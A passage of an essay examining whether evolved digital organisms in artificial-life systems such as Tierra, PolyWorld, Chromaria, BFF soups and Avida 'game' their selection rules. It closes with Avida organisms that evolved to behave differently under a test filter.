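Things change when someone turns the hope into a number, as Yaeger and his colleagues did in later experiments with PolyWorld. They borrowed a measure of neural complexity from neuroscience. The measure is high when the parts of a brain do different things but still influence one another, and low when the parts all behave alike or have no influence on one another.

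To test whether natural selection favours complexity, the researchers ran a normal simulation and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then ran it again with births and deaths at the same times, but had the software choose at random which animals reproduced and which died, so that the genomes changed only by drift. Complexity rose faster under natural selection at first, while the animals were adapting to their world. It then levelled off, apparently because the animals had become good enough at living there, and the drifting populations kept getting more complex.

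Selection ended up holding complexity back, which would disappoint anyone hoping for ever more complex brains, but the animals had no score to exploit.

The group also used neural complexity as an explicit fitness function, so that the software bred the animals with the most complex brains. This raised complexity. Under natural selection, more complex brains had tended to go with better adapted behaviour, but this link was absent when complexity rose because of direct breeding or drift.

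This could be specification gaming in the ordinary sense. The brains score well on the literal formula, but the score has lost the connection with capable behaviour that made it interesting. Whether to call it gaming depends on what the experimenters wanted from that run. If they only wanted a comparison, they got one. But someone who used the formula hoping to breed intelligent animals would have a legitimate complaint, of a kind Ray never had about Tierra.

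### Measuring open-endedness

Ray hoped for more than complexity. Measuring the rest requires a definition of open-ended evolution, which researchers have found surprisingly difficult to give. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (2016) offers a rough one, "the ability to continuously produce novelty and/or complexity", but this leaves open what counts as novelty or complexity.

A formal version shows the problem. Let $S_t$ be the state of a system at time $t$, and let $C$ be a measure of complexity. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), the system is open-ended with respect to $C$ if, whatever complexity it has reached, it is more complex at some other time:

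$$\forall t\ \exists t' : \; C(S_{t'}) > C(S_t)$$

The same work points out that a trivial program satisfies this condition by printing every possible string of symbols in order. The program succeeds by one measure of complexity, the length of a string's shortest description. Long random strings have no short description, so they count as very complex, and the program eventually prints them all. The work's results therefore depend on a further rule that random strings have low complexity.

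Arend Hintze made a similar point in 2019 with an evolving system. His agents start at the centre of a grid and follow paths set by their genomes, which are strings of the instructions left, right and forward. An agent earns points for each square it crosses, in inverse proportion to the number of other agents that crossed that square, which favours agents that go where the others don't.

Hintze measured a genome's complexity by its size after compression by a standard program, and this grew exponentially. Diversity, which he measured by the number of edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another, also grew exponentially. He argued that his model met all the requirements for open-ended evolution that several earlier publications had suggested. But the agents were only tracing longer and odder paths on a grid, which Hintze himself found underwhelming. He concluded that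 researchers needed better definitions of complexity and diversity, and shouldn't pursue open-endedness for its own sake.

Taylor disagreed. He thinks Hintze misread some of the requirements, including ones that Taylor himself had proposed, but his main argument is about what the model can't do. Taylor divides evolution into three processes: producing an organism from its genome, evaluating it, and reproducing it. In Hintze's model only evaluation can change, because an agent's score depends on where the other agents go, and even then the scoring formula is fixed. An instruction such as "left" always means left, so no genome can produce a new kind of action. The population can keep exploring its space of paths, but it can never discover anything that opens up a larger space. Taylor contrasts this with Sims's creatures, whose genes describe bodies that interact with simulated physics. That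 richness, which Taylor admires, also let some of the creatures gain speed by falling over.

Taylor also denies that open-endedness amounts to complexity plus diversity. A system that becomes impressively complex and then stops has met a different goal from one that keeps innovating. This seems right, and it explains why people found Tierra disappointing even though its early ecology was richer than anything in Hintze's model.

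The exchange follows a familiar pattern in which someone proposes a criterion, someone else finds a dull system that meets it, and the criterion has to change. Cisneros (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, lists requirements that Carlo Maley proposed in 1999, including unbounded diversity, continuing new adaptive activity and niches that arise within the system itself. He remarks that whenever researchers identify a requirement, later evidence forces them to refine it. Much the same happens to reward formulas, except that here a researcher usually goes looking for the loophole, and evolution isn't selecting for the criterion. Hintze's agents earned points for visiting quiet squares, not for the size of their compressed genomes. So his model shows that this measure of open-endedness could be gamed if anyone selected for it, not that evolution gamed it.

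Stricter definitions avoid the trivial cases but are harder to turn into a score. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes one, proposed by Banzhaf and colleagues, that starts with an observer's model of the system. New instances of things in the model are variation, a new type of thing or relationship is an innovation, and a change in the concepts needed to build the model is a transformation. An open-ended system must keep producing innovations and transformations. Hintze's paths would presumably count as variation. But a computer can't apply this test until someone supplies the model, and people could reasonably disagree about which model to use.

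Researchers still don't fully agree on how to define open-ended evolution, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). Some have nevertheless built systems that generate their own variety. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (Sayama, 2024) builds on an earlier model that gets its fitness values from a hash function, which turns any input into an arbitrary-looking number. The function can score combinations of any size, so evolution never runs out of larger ones to try. But a high score from such a function isn't an achievement in any ordinary sense, and it would be hard to say what gaming it would involve.

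Others have put measures back into the selection process. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) ranks patterns in Lenia, a smoother relative of Conway's Game of Life, on several objectives at once as a step towards open-ended evolution. A pattern that ranked highly there without being new in any interesting way would be gaming a specification, because someone wrote the ranking to get novelty.

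## The view that nothing is gamed

On the third view, Tierra's parasites gamed nothing, because there was no objective to game. They spread because they copied themselves faster than the programs around them. The Lenia ranking was written to find novel patterns, so a dull pattern could game it, but Tierra had no such ranking. The parasites are the best example for this view because Tierra's rules allowed everything they did and Ray was pleased to see them.

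### How a parasite copies itself

Tierra's ancestor marks its end with the pattern 1110 and the start of its copy procedure with 1100. If a bit flips in instruction 42, the third symbol of the copy procedure's marker, 1100 becomes 1110 and the organism has a false end marker about halfway along its genome. It then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, requests a block of that size, and copies its first 45 instructions into it.

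Ray named the offspring 45aaa, where the number is its length and the letters show that it was the first genotype of that length. It can measure itself, request memory and divide, but it has no copy procedure, so it can't reproduce alone. It can reproduce among complete organisms because its call to the copy procedure starts a search for the nearest 1100 that extends into its neighbours' code. The parasite's processor then runs a neighbour's copy procedure. The processor's registers, its small working memory, still hold the parasite's address and length, so the procedure copies the parasite. Control then returns to the parasite, which divides as usual.

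The host loses no processor time, because the parasite uses its own. Ray calls this informational parasitism and says it harms the host only through competition. That competition is serious, though, because parasites have little more than half as much code to copy and so replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts (Channon and Damper, 2000, *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*).

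Parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions of a run. They can't take over the soup completely, because when hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copy procedure to use one. Their calls fail, the errors move them towards the head of the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover as the parasites die.

Ray also tested how parasites affect the variety of organisms in the soup. He started with hosts of 20 different lengths and let them compete for 30 million instructions, after which only the eight shortest remained. When he started the same community with 45aaa added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that parasites can help preserve the diversity that Ray hoped for.

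### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Some organisms with 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray placed the parasite 45aaa between two copies of one such genotype, 79aab, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it could coexist indefinitely with the ancestor. In soups that he left to evolve, hosts of length 79 sometimes dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.

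Occasionally a parasite with 51 instructions overcame the hosts' immunity. The successful genotype, 51aao, descended from 45aaa in one step, when seven instructions of unknown origin replaced one. Ray tested the 14 earlier genotypes of the same length against 79aab, and none could invade. He doesn't explain how the immunity worked or how 51aao got around it.

Other hosts evolved to take over the parasites' processors. Ray called these hosts hyper-parasites and worked out how one of them, 80gai, does this. Normally the copy procedure returns control to whichever program called it. In 80gai, it jumps to 80gai's own reproduction loop, so a parasite's processor that enters the procedure never returns to the parasite's code. After each copy, 80gai measures itself again, which replaces the parasite's address and length in the registers with its own. From then on, the parasite's processor makes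 copies of 80gai.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left communities of closely related programs. Some of their descendants could copy themselves only in groups. When one of these, 61acg, needs to measure itself again, it jumps to a pattern at the end of a genome instead of one at the beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands in that neighbour's tail, and the processor runs on across the boundary into the start of 61acg. Without such a neighbour, the jump fails. Ray thought the benefit was a shorter genome, and these programs were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor. They had shortened their patterns from four symbols to three, which left only eight possible patterns, and relying on a neighbour helped them manage with so few.

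Cheaters then evolved that exploited this arrangement. The genotype 27aab, only 27 instructions long, sits between two cooperating programs. When the processor passes from one to the other, 27aab catches it, loads its own address and length into the registers, and sends the processor to a point after the step where the second program would have measured itself. The second program's processor then copies the cheater.

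The sequence made such an impression because no rule in Tierra refers to parasites, immunity or cooperation. Channon and Damper were less impressed, because very little needs to change in the ancestor to start it. One flipped bit makes the parasite. Another, in the jump that ends the copying loop, makes the ancestor both immune and a hyper-parasite, because it then measures itself again after each reproduction. A parasite that uses this modified copy procedure gets one copy of itself, and then its processor starts copying the host.

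Channon and Damper point out that evolution may have taken a different route to somewhat different programs. But they think Tierra's four-symbol patterns made these changes unusually easy, and that complex programs would need longer patterns, for which random changes would rarely produce matches. That is a good reason to doubt how far evolution in Tierra could have gone, but it doesn't show that the parasites gamed anything.

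### Ray's case for natural selection

Ray wanted his organisms to exploit one another, and he left each one's code open for the others to run. When he introduced Tierra's operating system, he wrote that programs would "evolve so as to exploit these features to their advantage". The quotation comes from the paper that reported the parasites, so it isn't evidence that he predicted them. But it does show that they differ from a simulator bug, where the designer wrongly assumes that the software rules something out.

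His argument for natural selection depends on the organisms copying themselves. He called simulations with predefined genes and fitness functions "dead ended, not alive", because evolution in them can only improve what the programmer thought of. When organisms copy themselves, what helps them reproduce can change as they evolve.

In Tierra, an organism's success at first depended on copying itself in few instructions and avoiding the reaper. Once parasites appeared, it also depended on having a copy procedure that they couldn't use. Ray compares this to algae living before there were any herbivores, which succeed by turning sunlight and nutrients into new cells efficiently. If one kind of alga then starts to engulf others, success also depends on how well it can find, catch and digest them, and how well they can avoid it.

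People who write fitness functions have run into the difficulty that Ray wanted to avoid. Channon and Damper describe how Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried and failed to evolve schooling in artificial fish. The three researchers found it hard to write a formula that captured schooling, and thought this could be at least as difficult as designing the fish's controllers by hand. Dropping the formula avoids this problem but also removes the usual way to select for schooling.

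However, whether organisms copy themselves seems to matter less than Ray thought. The important question is how much of the basis for selection someone decided beforehand. In PolyWorld, no score determines which animals breed once the population sustains itself, even though the animals don't copy themselves. Avida's organisms do copy themselves, but a researcher's task rewards usually affect which ones spread. The theory may have other gaps too. According to *Creativity in Evolution*, the thinking behind systems like Tierra usually leaves out issues that matter for creative evolution, and the design of the environment deserves more attention.

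Ray came closer to this position a few years later. *Karl Sims -- Virtual Creatures* (Ray, 1997) discusses an experiment in which two evolving populations of block creatures competed in pairs for possession of a block. Sims had specified the contest, but each creature's chances also depended on what its opponents had evolved to do. Ray said that a large part of the fitness function therefore lay "outside of the specification of the system", and that the experiment involved a significant component of natural selection.

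This makes natural selection a matter of degree, and it suggests a more careful version of the view. Organisms can game the part of the selection that someone specified, such as the rule for possessing the block, but not the part that comes from living among other evolving organisms, because nobody specified it.

Channon and Damper's distinction between two kinds of surprise fits this view. Under artificial selection, a solution may exploit a property of the evolved bodies that the experimenter didn't know about. They attribute this surprise to the experimenter's ignorance and don't count it as evolution producing something new. Sims's falling towers seem to be an example, since his speed formula was the same before and after they evolved. The parasites, however, changed what other programs needed to survive.

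Yaeger's cannibals are a harder case for this view than Tierra's parasites, because Yaeger considered PolyWorld's free energy a mistake. A defender can reply that taking advantage of a mistake isn't the same as gaming an objective. If pigeons nest on a ledge that an architect accidentally made suitable for them, he may want to change the ledge, but the pigeons were never supposed to be doing something else for him.

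### Reproduction as a minimal criterion

Someone who believes in an implicit objective could answer that the parasites, the immune hosts and the cheaters all succeeded by the same standard, since they all left descendants. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley agree that the standard stayed the same, but they don't describe it as a score to increase. In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), they argue that all successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria of survival and reproduction, and that evolution discovers many ways to meet them. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* similarly describes nature as guided by a single constraint, to survive long enough to reproduce.

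The idea grew out of work on robots in mazes. A method called novelty search rewards robots for behaving in new ways, regardless of how well they perform. According to Soros and colleagues, it worked well in closed mazes, but when robots could wander outside, it got stuck exploring endless pointless variations. Lehman and Stanley therefore allowed only robots that stayed inside the maze to be selected, and gave no extra credit for staying inside especially well.

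A search normally starts without having reached its objective and rewards progress towards it. The robot arm in the Lego example started without a stack, but Tierra's ancestor could copy itself before anything had evolved. If reproduction were the objective, the run would have achieved it at the start, and the next few billion instructions of evolution would be hard to explain as progress towards it.

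This also fits a broader argument in Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), which disputes the idea that great achievements come from relentlessly measuring progress towards an ambitious goal, and reinterprets natural evolution in one chapter. If they are right, it would be a mistake to look for a goal behind evolution's achievements just because they are impressive.

But Tierra doesn't fit the definition of a minimal criterion very well, because organisms there benefit from exceeding it by reproducing more often. Ray described one 89-instruction organism as a "metabolic cripple" because it could copy itself but needed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal. It met the criterion, but it died out in competition with an organism of length 79 in under a million instructions.

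The hyper-parasites are a problem for the idea that speed of copying is the objective. They had about as many instructions as the ancestor, yet they displaced parasites a little over half their length by using the parasites' processors to copy themselves. Speed helped the parasites invade the ancestor's descendants, but it didn't save them from the hyper-parasites. So although organisms compete beyond the minimal criterion, this competition doesn't give them a fixed trait to maximise.

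### When the criterion is too cheap

The hypothetical organism that qualifies to breed because it was born in the right corner of the map has a close counterpart in Chromaria, a world that Soros and colleagues built to study minimal criteria.

Chromaria's creatures are coloured images with neural networks that steer them around a flat world. To reproduce, a creature must find a place where the colours on the ground match its own and plant itself there. The software sorts the pixels of the creature and of the ground into eight colours, compares the proportions, and accepts the attempt if the match is close enough. The creature's body then stays there as part of the landscape, and the software gives it offspring that start life on top of it.

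A newborn that looked like its parent would often already be standing on matching colours, so it could meet the colour rule and plant itself without moving. The designers wanted creatures that moved around to find suitable places, so they made the software reject any attempt to plant during the first 25 steps of a creature's life. Planting without moving would have been specification gaming even though this world has no fitness function, so the absence of one isn't enough to show that nothing is gamed.

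Soros and colleagues used Chromaria to test how strict a criterion for reproduction should be. They ran 50 simulations of 350,000 reproductions each. Twenty used a moderate matching threshold of 87.5 per cent, ten used 95 per cent and ten used 75 per cent. In the remaining ten, every creature reproduced whatever it did. The worlds stagnated when the criterion was extremely strict or absent, and diversified in an orderly way in between.

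When reproduction is too easy, evolution may not produce much of interest. Other worlds avoid this partly because rivals make reproduction harder. Soros and colleagues cite the fighting in PolyWorld and the replacement of organisms by others' offspring in Avida. Tierra's immune hosts likewise made reproduction harder for the parasite 45aaa, which could persist among ancestors but not among copies of 79aab.

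But rivals don't guarantee sophisticated behaviour. Channon and Damper describe Geb, a grid world with no fitness function, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*. Neural networks control Geb's organisms, which can reproduce, fight, turn or move forward. In every run they had carried out, the first species to dominate turned constantly in one direction while trying to fight and reproduce at the same time.

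In this simple strategy, each organism mates with the one in front of it and then kills it. The strategy works because the software puts the newborn in the square beyond the victim, out of the killer's way, if that square is empty. The spinning organisms also keep one another moving by stimulating one another's neural networks, and an attacker has to time its approach precisely or spiral in faster than they turn.

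The spinners didn't show the increasingly complex behaviour that Channon and Damper wanted, but they didn't imitate it either, and no rule rewarded them for looking complex. Their killing also left plenty of empty space, in which other organisms could at least briefly exist. In one case, a later species evolved that overcame the collective behaviour of an earlier one. Someone can find the spinners dull and still agree that they gamed nothing, because they did reproduce, however simple their method.

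### Fitness as a record of what selection did

Another argument for the view is that people mistake the number of descendants, which is a measurement, for a target. Biologists count descendants to find out which variants selection favoured and how strongly, and they can use the same method even when the traits that selection favours change completely.

In Tierra, the ancestor measures itself only once, which saves it 26 instructions, or about 3 per cent, on every later copy. In a soup without parasites, a program that measured itself again before each copy would simply be slower. When there are parasites, the same change lets a host take over their processors. Counting descendants would therefore show selection acting against the trait in one soup and for it in the other. It would be true to say that selection's objective in both soups was more descendants, but only because we used the number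 of descendants to decide which variant selection had favoured.

One could object that the same is true of learning to play Go. The best tactics change as a program's opponents improve, but the objective is still to win. On this comparison, reproducing corresponds to winning, and the traits are only tactics.

When a program learns Go by playing, the training software works out who won and uses the result to adjust the program. If someone changed the software to reward losing, the same process would train a program to lose. Tierra has no step that judges a result and uses it to adjust the organisms. Ray did run software that monitored reproduction, which he called the genebank manager. When a new genotype had replicated twice and produced at least one exact copy of itself, the manager named it and saved it to disk. Over several days it collected more than 29,000 self-replicating genotypes.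 If Ray had switched it off, he would have lost the record, but the organisms would have gone on evolving in the same way.

The clearest difference between an objective and what happens in Tierra seems to be that a reward or fitness function is a cause of what gets selected, and somebody can change it while leaving everything else alone. Nobody can do this with the number of descendants, because changing how many descendants a variant leaves is the same as changing the outcome of selection.

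Some researchers who favour natural selection still talk about implicit fitness functions. Channon and Damper use the term for energy in PolyWorld, which they worried might dominate selection there, and they left energy out of Geb partly for this reason. Energy is important in PolyWorld, and Yaeger accounted for it incorrectly. But an animal that collected a lot of energy and never mated would leave no descendants, so energy is better understood as something animals need than as the score they compete on.

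### Does "fitness" then say anything?

If fitness only records which variants spread, the claim that the fittest variants spread appears to mean only that the variants that spread are the ones that spread. Ray's claim that organisms "invent their own fitness functions" would likewise add nothing to the observation that different variants spread at different times.

Ray anticipated part of this objection. He called it "nearly tautological" to say that genotypes which leave more of their genes in future generations become more common. He thought the claim was not a tautology because particular adaptations help organisms pass on their genes, and these can be studied. For example, one can trace 80gai's jumps and registers to explain why it defeats parasites, without counting how many copies it left.

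Philosophers of biology have a more general answer, the propensity interpretation. On this reading, fitness is the number of offspring that an organism can be expected to leave, given its traits and its surroundings, and not the number that it actually leaves. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in a passage quoted by the Nature Institute, likewise states natural selection in terms of organisms that differ in their "ability to survive and reproduce". An organism can have an ability and be unlucky. One way to write this down is

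$$w(g,e)=\sum_{n} n\,P(n\mid g,e)$$

where $g$ is the organism's genome, $e$ is its environment, including the other organisms in it, and $P(n\mid g,e)$ is the probability that it leaves $n$ offspring.

Suppose one program has an even chance of leaving four offspring or none, and another always leaves one. The first is fitter because its expected number of offspring is two, even when it happens to leave none. A fitter variant can therefore fail to spread in a particular case, so researchers can test over many cases whether fitter variants tend to spread.

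Ray ran tests of this kind. He put saved genotypes in new soups with evolution switched off and watched which ones could persist together. The results showed what 45aaa and 79aab could do, not just what had happened to them in the run where they evolved.

The formula also gives a clear meaning to Ray's claim that organisms invent fitness functions. A genome's expected number of offspring depends on $e$, which includes other organisms. When immune hosts become common, they lower the expected number for 45aaa without changing any of its 45 instructions. So there is some truth in the claim, although "invent" is a metaphor and "fitness function" doesn't mean what it meant for Sims. Sims wrote a formula that his software used to choose which creatures bred, whereas in Tierra the formula summarises the combined effects of the organisms and the rules.

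The phrase can mislead people because it suggests that the organisms have objectives. In *Emergence* (1995), a later version of his discussion, Ray wrote both that an implicit fitness function would favour programs that copy themselves with less processor time, and that the creatures "invent their own games". If the first remark describes an objective, parasites satisfy it very well, since they need much less processor time than their hosts to copy themselves. If the second is meant literally, an organism could violate intentions about the new games only if someone had such intentions, and programs with a few dozen instructions don't have intentions.

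On the propensity interpretation, fitness is a real property of organisms, and selection tends to increase the share of those that have more of it. This arguably doesn't make fitness a goal, because many things have tendencies without having goals. A glass is fragile because it would probably break if someone dropped it, but breaking isn't its purpose, so a glass that survives a fall hasn't gamed an objective.

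Another answer is that the expected number of offspring depends on how far ahead one looks. In the Avida experiment on mutation rates, the lineages that won within 40 generations weren't the ones that would have adapted furthest over thousands, so which were fitter depends on the period a researcher chooses. If the objective were in a specification, someone would have had to write down when to measure it.

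## How much of the selection rule did the designer write?

Tierra's selection rule includes everything in the code that affects which organisms reproduce and die, whether or not anyone meant it as a score. Ray wrote two parts of that rule, the slicer and the reaper, though nobody wrote down when to measure success. Someone who thinks reproduction is an implicit objective can treat the whole selection rule as the specification. Someone who thinks the organisms game nothing will say that a rule is a specification only if its author wrote it to get a particular outcome. It helps to compare worlds whose designers wrote very little of the selection rule with worlds whose designers wrote a lot of it.

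### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both start with an organism that a person wrote to copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without one. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in BFF, and nearly all the others do nothing. The instructions move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, loop, and copy one byte from one pointer's position to the other's.

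In each round, or epoch, the software picks random pairs of programs, joins each pair end to end into one string and runs it as a program. It then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup. Code and data share the same string, so a program can rewrite itself and its partner. The number of programs never changes, and the software doesn't test or rank them.

Suppose a program $S$ happens to contain a loop that copies its own bytes into the second half of the string. When $S$ comes first in a pair, it overwrites its partner $F$, whatever $F$ contained:

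$$S + F \rightarrow 2S$$

There are now two copies of $S$, and each can do the same to other partners. A lone replicator is still fragile, because half the time it comes second, and its partner's code may then destroy it.

The researchers looked for takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, because a soup full of copies compresses much better than its mix of bytes would predict. Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They were rarely there from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 epochs, compared with 22 per cent when the researchers planted one hand-written replicator. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

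Some of the same researchers have since revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that can spot a replicator before it takes over. It runs a program next to random bytes, does the same with the resulting copy, and after five generations checks how much of the program is still there. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs at random, with no interaction, took about 29 million when every byte value was equally likely, but only 450,000 when half the bytes were instructions. So random drawing can find replicators faster than interaction can, at least if someone chooses a suitable mix of bytes. But a takeover requires interaction, because a replicator can't spread among programs that never interact.

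This makes it hard to see reproduction as a goal of these worlds from the beginning. When Knierim and colleagues drew programs at random, there was no selection before the first replicator appeared. In the soup, nobody rewarded a program for coming close to copying itself.

The soups in which no replicators emerged are even harder to reconcile with a built-in objective. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes. They then made a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator. In both, the soup stayed almost completely random after billions of executions, although a replicator that the researchers planted would often take over. These soups paired, ran and split their programs just as the BFF soups did. If those rules made copying an objective, the SUBLEQ soups had the same objective, but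 no program in them was any closer to meeting it than another. An objective can exist without being met, but the only candidate for one here is a rule that returns both halves of a string to the soup whatever they contain.

The researchers did sometimes change the rules to get replicators they found more interesting. In one version of the experiment, all the code sat on a single long string. When the two pointers started in the same place, simple replicators without loops quickly took over. Moving one pointer's starting position let replicators with loops arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also describe an older system, made of functions that act on other functions. It often filled up with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so some experiments ban that function. These changes are closer to Ray's hopes for complexity than to Sims's repair of his speed formula, because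 the dull replicators weren't scoring well on anything.

Other recent work also distinguishes worlds by where the copying comes from. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts Tierra's hand-written program with replicators that emerge on their own, including some that John Koza found by randomly searching Lisp programs. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) describes a chemistry of colliding functions in which reproduction "emerges spontaneously", partly from the dynamics and partly from reagents the researchers add. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea back to Barricelli's "numerical organisms", number patterns in which self-replicating structures formed from simple local rules.

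Researchers can design much more of a soup's selection rule without scoring any programs. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) used programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and gave each program 24 units of energy per epoch. Every instruction uses one unit, and a program with more energy than its partner runs faster. The researchers also added STEAL, an instruction that takes energy from the partner but gives the stealing program only 80 per cent of it. In any single encounter, a program gains more energy by stealing than by not stealing.

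Replicators still arose from random bytes, and stealing stayed rare. Jha and colleagues explain that theft destroys energy both programs need, which slows them down and can stop the thief from finishing its own copy. In a test without mutation, thieves did significantly worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16. They call programs that don't steal "cooperative", although these programs also reproduce by overwriting their partners.

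A program that stole constantly in this world would be exploiting its neighbours, but with an instruction that the designers included for that purpose. They set what a program would gain and lose by stealing, and left open which programs would spread. So a designer can write a large part of the selection rule without specifying an outcome.

### Tierra's setting for size

Ray's world also contains a rule that favours a particular trait, because the experimenter can make processor time depend on genome length. Ray made the length of an organism's turn proportional to its genome length $L$ raised to a power $p$, which he called the slicer power. Tierra's ancestor executes about ten instructions for every instruction it copies. If other organisms are about as efficient, the number of turns that one copy takes is roughly

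$$\frac{10L}{c\,L^{p}} = \frac{10}{c}\,L^{1-p}$$

where $c$ is a constant that sets how long the turns are.

If $p$ is 0, every organism gets a turn of the same size, and the 45-instruction parasite needs about 56 per cent as many turns as its 80-instruction host. If $p$ is 1, length cancels out and both need the same number. If $p$ is 2, the parasite needs about 1.8 times as many turns as the host.

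Small parasites multiplied when Ray favoured short genomes, and he used this setting for his detailed studies of competition. A small difference in length wasn't enough to decide the contest. Organisms of length 79 settled into stable cycles with organisms of length 80 or 81, but drove those of length 93 extinct after about six million instructions.

When Ray favoured long genomes, they usually grew by small steps. He remarked that they didn't grow by "a trivial concatenation of creatures end-to-end". If the setting had been a request for long programs, concatenation would have been the obvious exploit, since several copies of the ancestor joined together would get longer turns without doing anything new.

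Even then, whether it was an exploit would depend on why Ray wanted the length. He seems to have varied the setting to see what would evolve under each. In his longest runs he made it neutral and let organisms search much further for patterns, so that large ones could evolve if the way their programs worked gave them some advantage. But someone could set the power above one because they hoped longer programs would be cleverer. Long genomes full of junk would then satisfy the rule but not its purpose. The code would be the same as Ray's, but only this person would have written a specification.

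### Rewards for logic in Avida

Avida's standard set-up is less ambiguous because the researcher lists the tasks to reward. Performing one raises an organism's merit, which increases its share of processor time. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* separates the instructions an organism needs to copy itself from those it needs to perform operations on numbers. A lineage needs the copying instructions to survive in any Avida world, but the value of the others depends on the researcher's list.

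The best-known experiment with these rewards is in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), which tested whether evolution could produce a complex ability that depends on many instructions working together. The main example was EQU, the operation that tests whether two inputs agree bit by bit. When simpler logic operations also earned rewards, EQU evolved in about half the populations. It never evolved in the control populations, where only EQU earned a reward.

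The simpler operations mattered because an organism could reuse parts of their code. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* reports that the first organisms to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, so most of the necessary code was already in place. No particular simple operation was essential, and different populations could take different routes. But selection had to favour some of the intermediate steps, because otherwise nothing would have preserved the partly evolved code.

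This experiment changed the reward without changing the copying, which nobody can do with the number of descendants. The populations evolved differently as a result, so the list of tasks is a literal specification that helps cause what evolves.

However, a literal specification doesn't mean that organisms will game it. Avida rewards EQU only when an organism's output matches the right answer, so an organism that earns the reward is doing what the researchers hoped to see. The populations that never evolved EQU, the most valuable operation, weren't gaming the rule either, although they could collect rewards for simpler operations. Lenski and colleagues were asking whether and how EQU would evolve, so a population without it was a result. An engineer who needed a working EQU program would have been disappointed, but the population would only have got stuck, as the ones in the mutation-rate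 experiment did.

### A soup with an exam

How much of the selection rule a designer writes doesn't depend on whether the designer also wrote the first replicator. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random Z80 programs, as Jha and colleagues did, but divided 524,288 of them among 32 grids and assigned each grid a polynomial to compute. Before a program can interact with another, the software runs it alone on three inputs. A program that gets all three answers right is normally certain to interact, while any other has a 30 per cent chance.

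Passing this test only gives a program more opportunities to copy itself, if it can. The first replicators to spread used all 32 of their bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they overwrote programs that could do the sums. Later replicators used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This took up only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic in the same program. The researchers' test was therefore only part of the selection rule, and at first it had less effect than selection for copying, which they didn't write.

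They also added a penalty for slow programs. A program that passes interacts with probability

$$p = 1 - C\,\frac{k}{512}$$

where $k$ is the average number of steps it took in the test and $C$ sets the size of the penalty. With their usual value of $C$, which is 0.3, a program that took 50 steps would have a 97 per cent chance of interacting, and one that used all 512 would have a 70 per cent chance.

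Many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. During the test, the software put the input, a number from 0 to 15, in one of the processor's registers. During interactions, it always set that register to zero. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check the register and stop early only if it wasn't zero, so they could save steps in the test and still run their copying code when they had a partner. This check became more common as the penalty grew.

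Cicala and colleagues introduced the penalty to see whether programs would become more efficient, and applied it only while the software was testing them. The programs behaved differently during the test and became more efficient there, and the researchers reported the conditional stopping as a sophisticated adaptation. The same behaviour would have been a way around the penalty if the researchers had wanted programs to use fewer steps everywhere.

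### Playing dead

Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted a test to show how organisms behaved elsewhere, but they behaved differently in the test. He was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. According to Lehman and colleagues, an organism could benefit from performing tasks, which made it replicate faster, or from becoming less vulnerable to harmful mutations. Ofria wanted to study the second effect without the first, so he tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster.

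Whenever a mutation occurred, his software paused the world, ran the mutant by itself in a separate test, and compared its speed of replication with its parent's. It deleted any mutant that was faster and left the others in the population. Writing $r$ for the replication rate, the filter deleted a mutant if

$$r_{\text{test}}(\text{mutant}) > r_{\text{test}}(\text{parent})$$

but Ofria cared about the rates in the world where the organisms lived. He expected those rates to stop rising. They stayed constant at first, and then began to rise again.

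He found that he had been using the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognised these inputs. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal "playing dead" in front of a predator.

A mutant that played dead passed the test because an organism that doesn't replicate can't replicate faster than its parent. After that, the test couldn't detect any improvement in how fast the organism replicated outside it. The test may even have preserved this behavior. If the software measured parents in the same test, it would have deleted any mutant that stopped playing dead, because that mutant would have looked faster than its parent.

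Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs that organisms received in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms had evolved to use the randomness to perform the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. A mutant that performed such a task half the time had an even chance of skipping it during the test and surviving. Back in the normal environment, it could perform the task and replicate faster. Because the software tested only new mutants, exact copies of a survivor would presumably have faced no further test.

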